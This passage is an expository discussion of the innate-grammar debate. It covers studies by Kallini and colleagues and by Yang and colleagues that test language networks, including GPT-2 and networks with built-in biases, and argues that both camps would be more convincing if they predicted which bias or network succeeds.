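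Supporters of inborn grammar can also protect their core claim from contrary evidence. Kallini and colleagues mention the claim that all human languages can nest one phrase inside another, and a reported exception. Defenders can reply that speakers of that language have the ability but don't use it. Yang and colleagues also tested networks with three built-in biases, two of them specific to language. The biases improved the networks' grammar in general but didn't consistently help with the constructions in the poverty argument. Supporters of inborn grammar can say that these were the wrong biases, just as supporters of general-purpose learning can say that GPT-2 is the wrong network. Either reply would be more convincing with a prediction of which bias or network will succeed.
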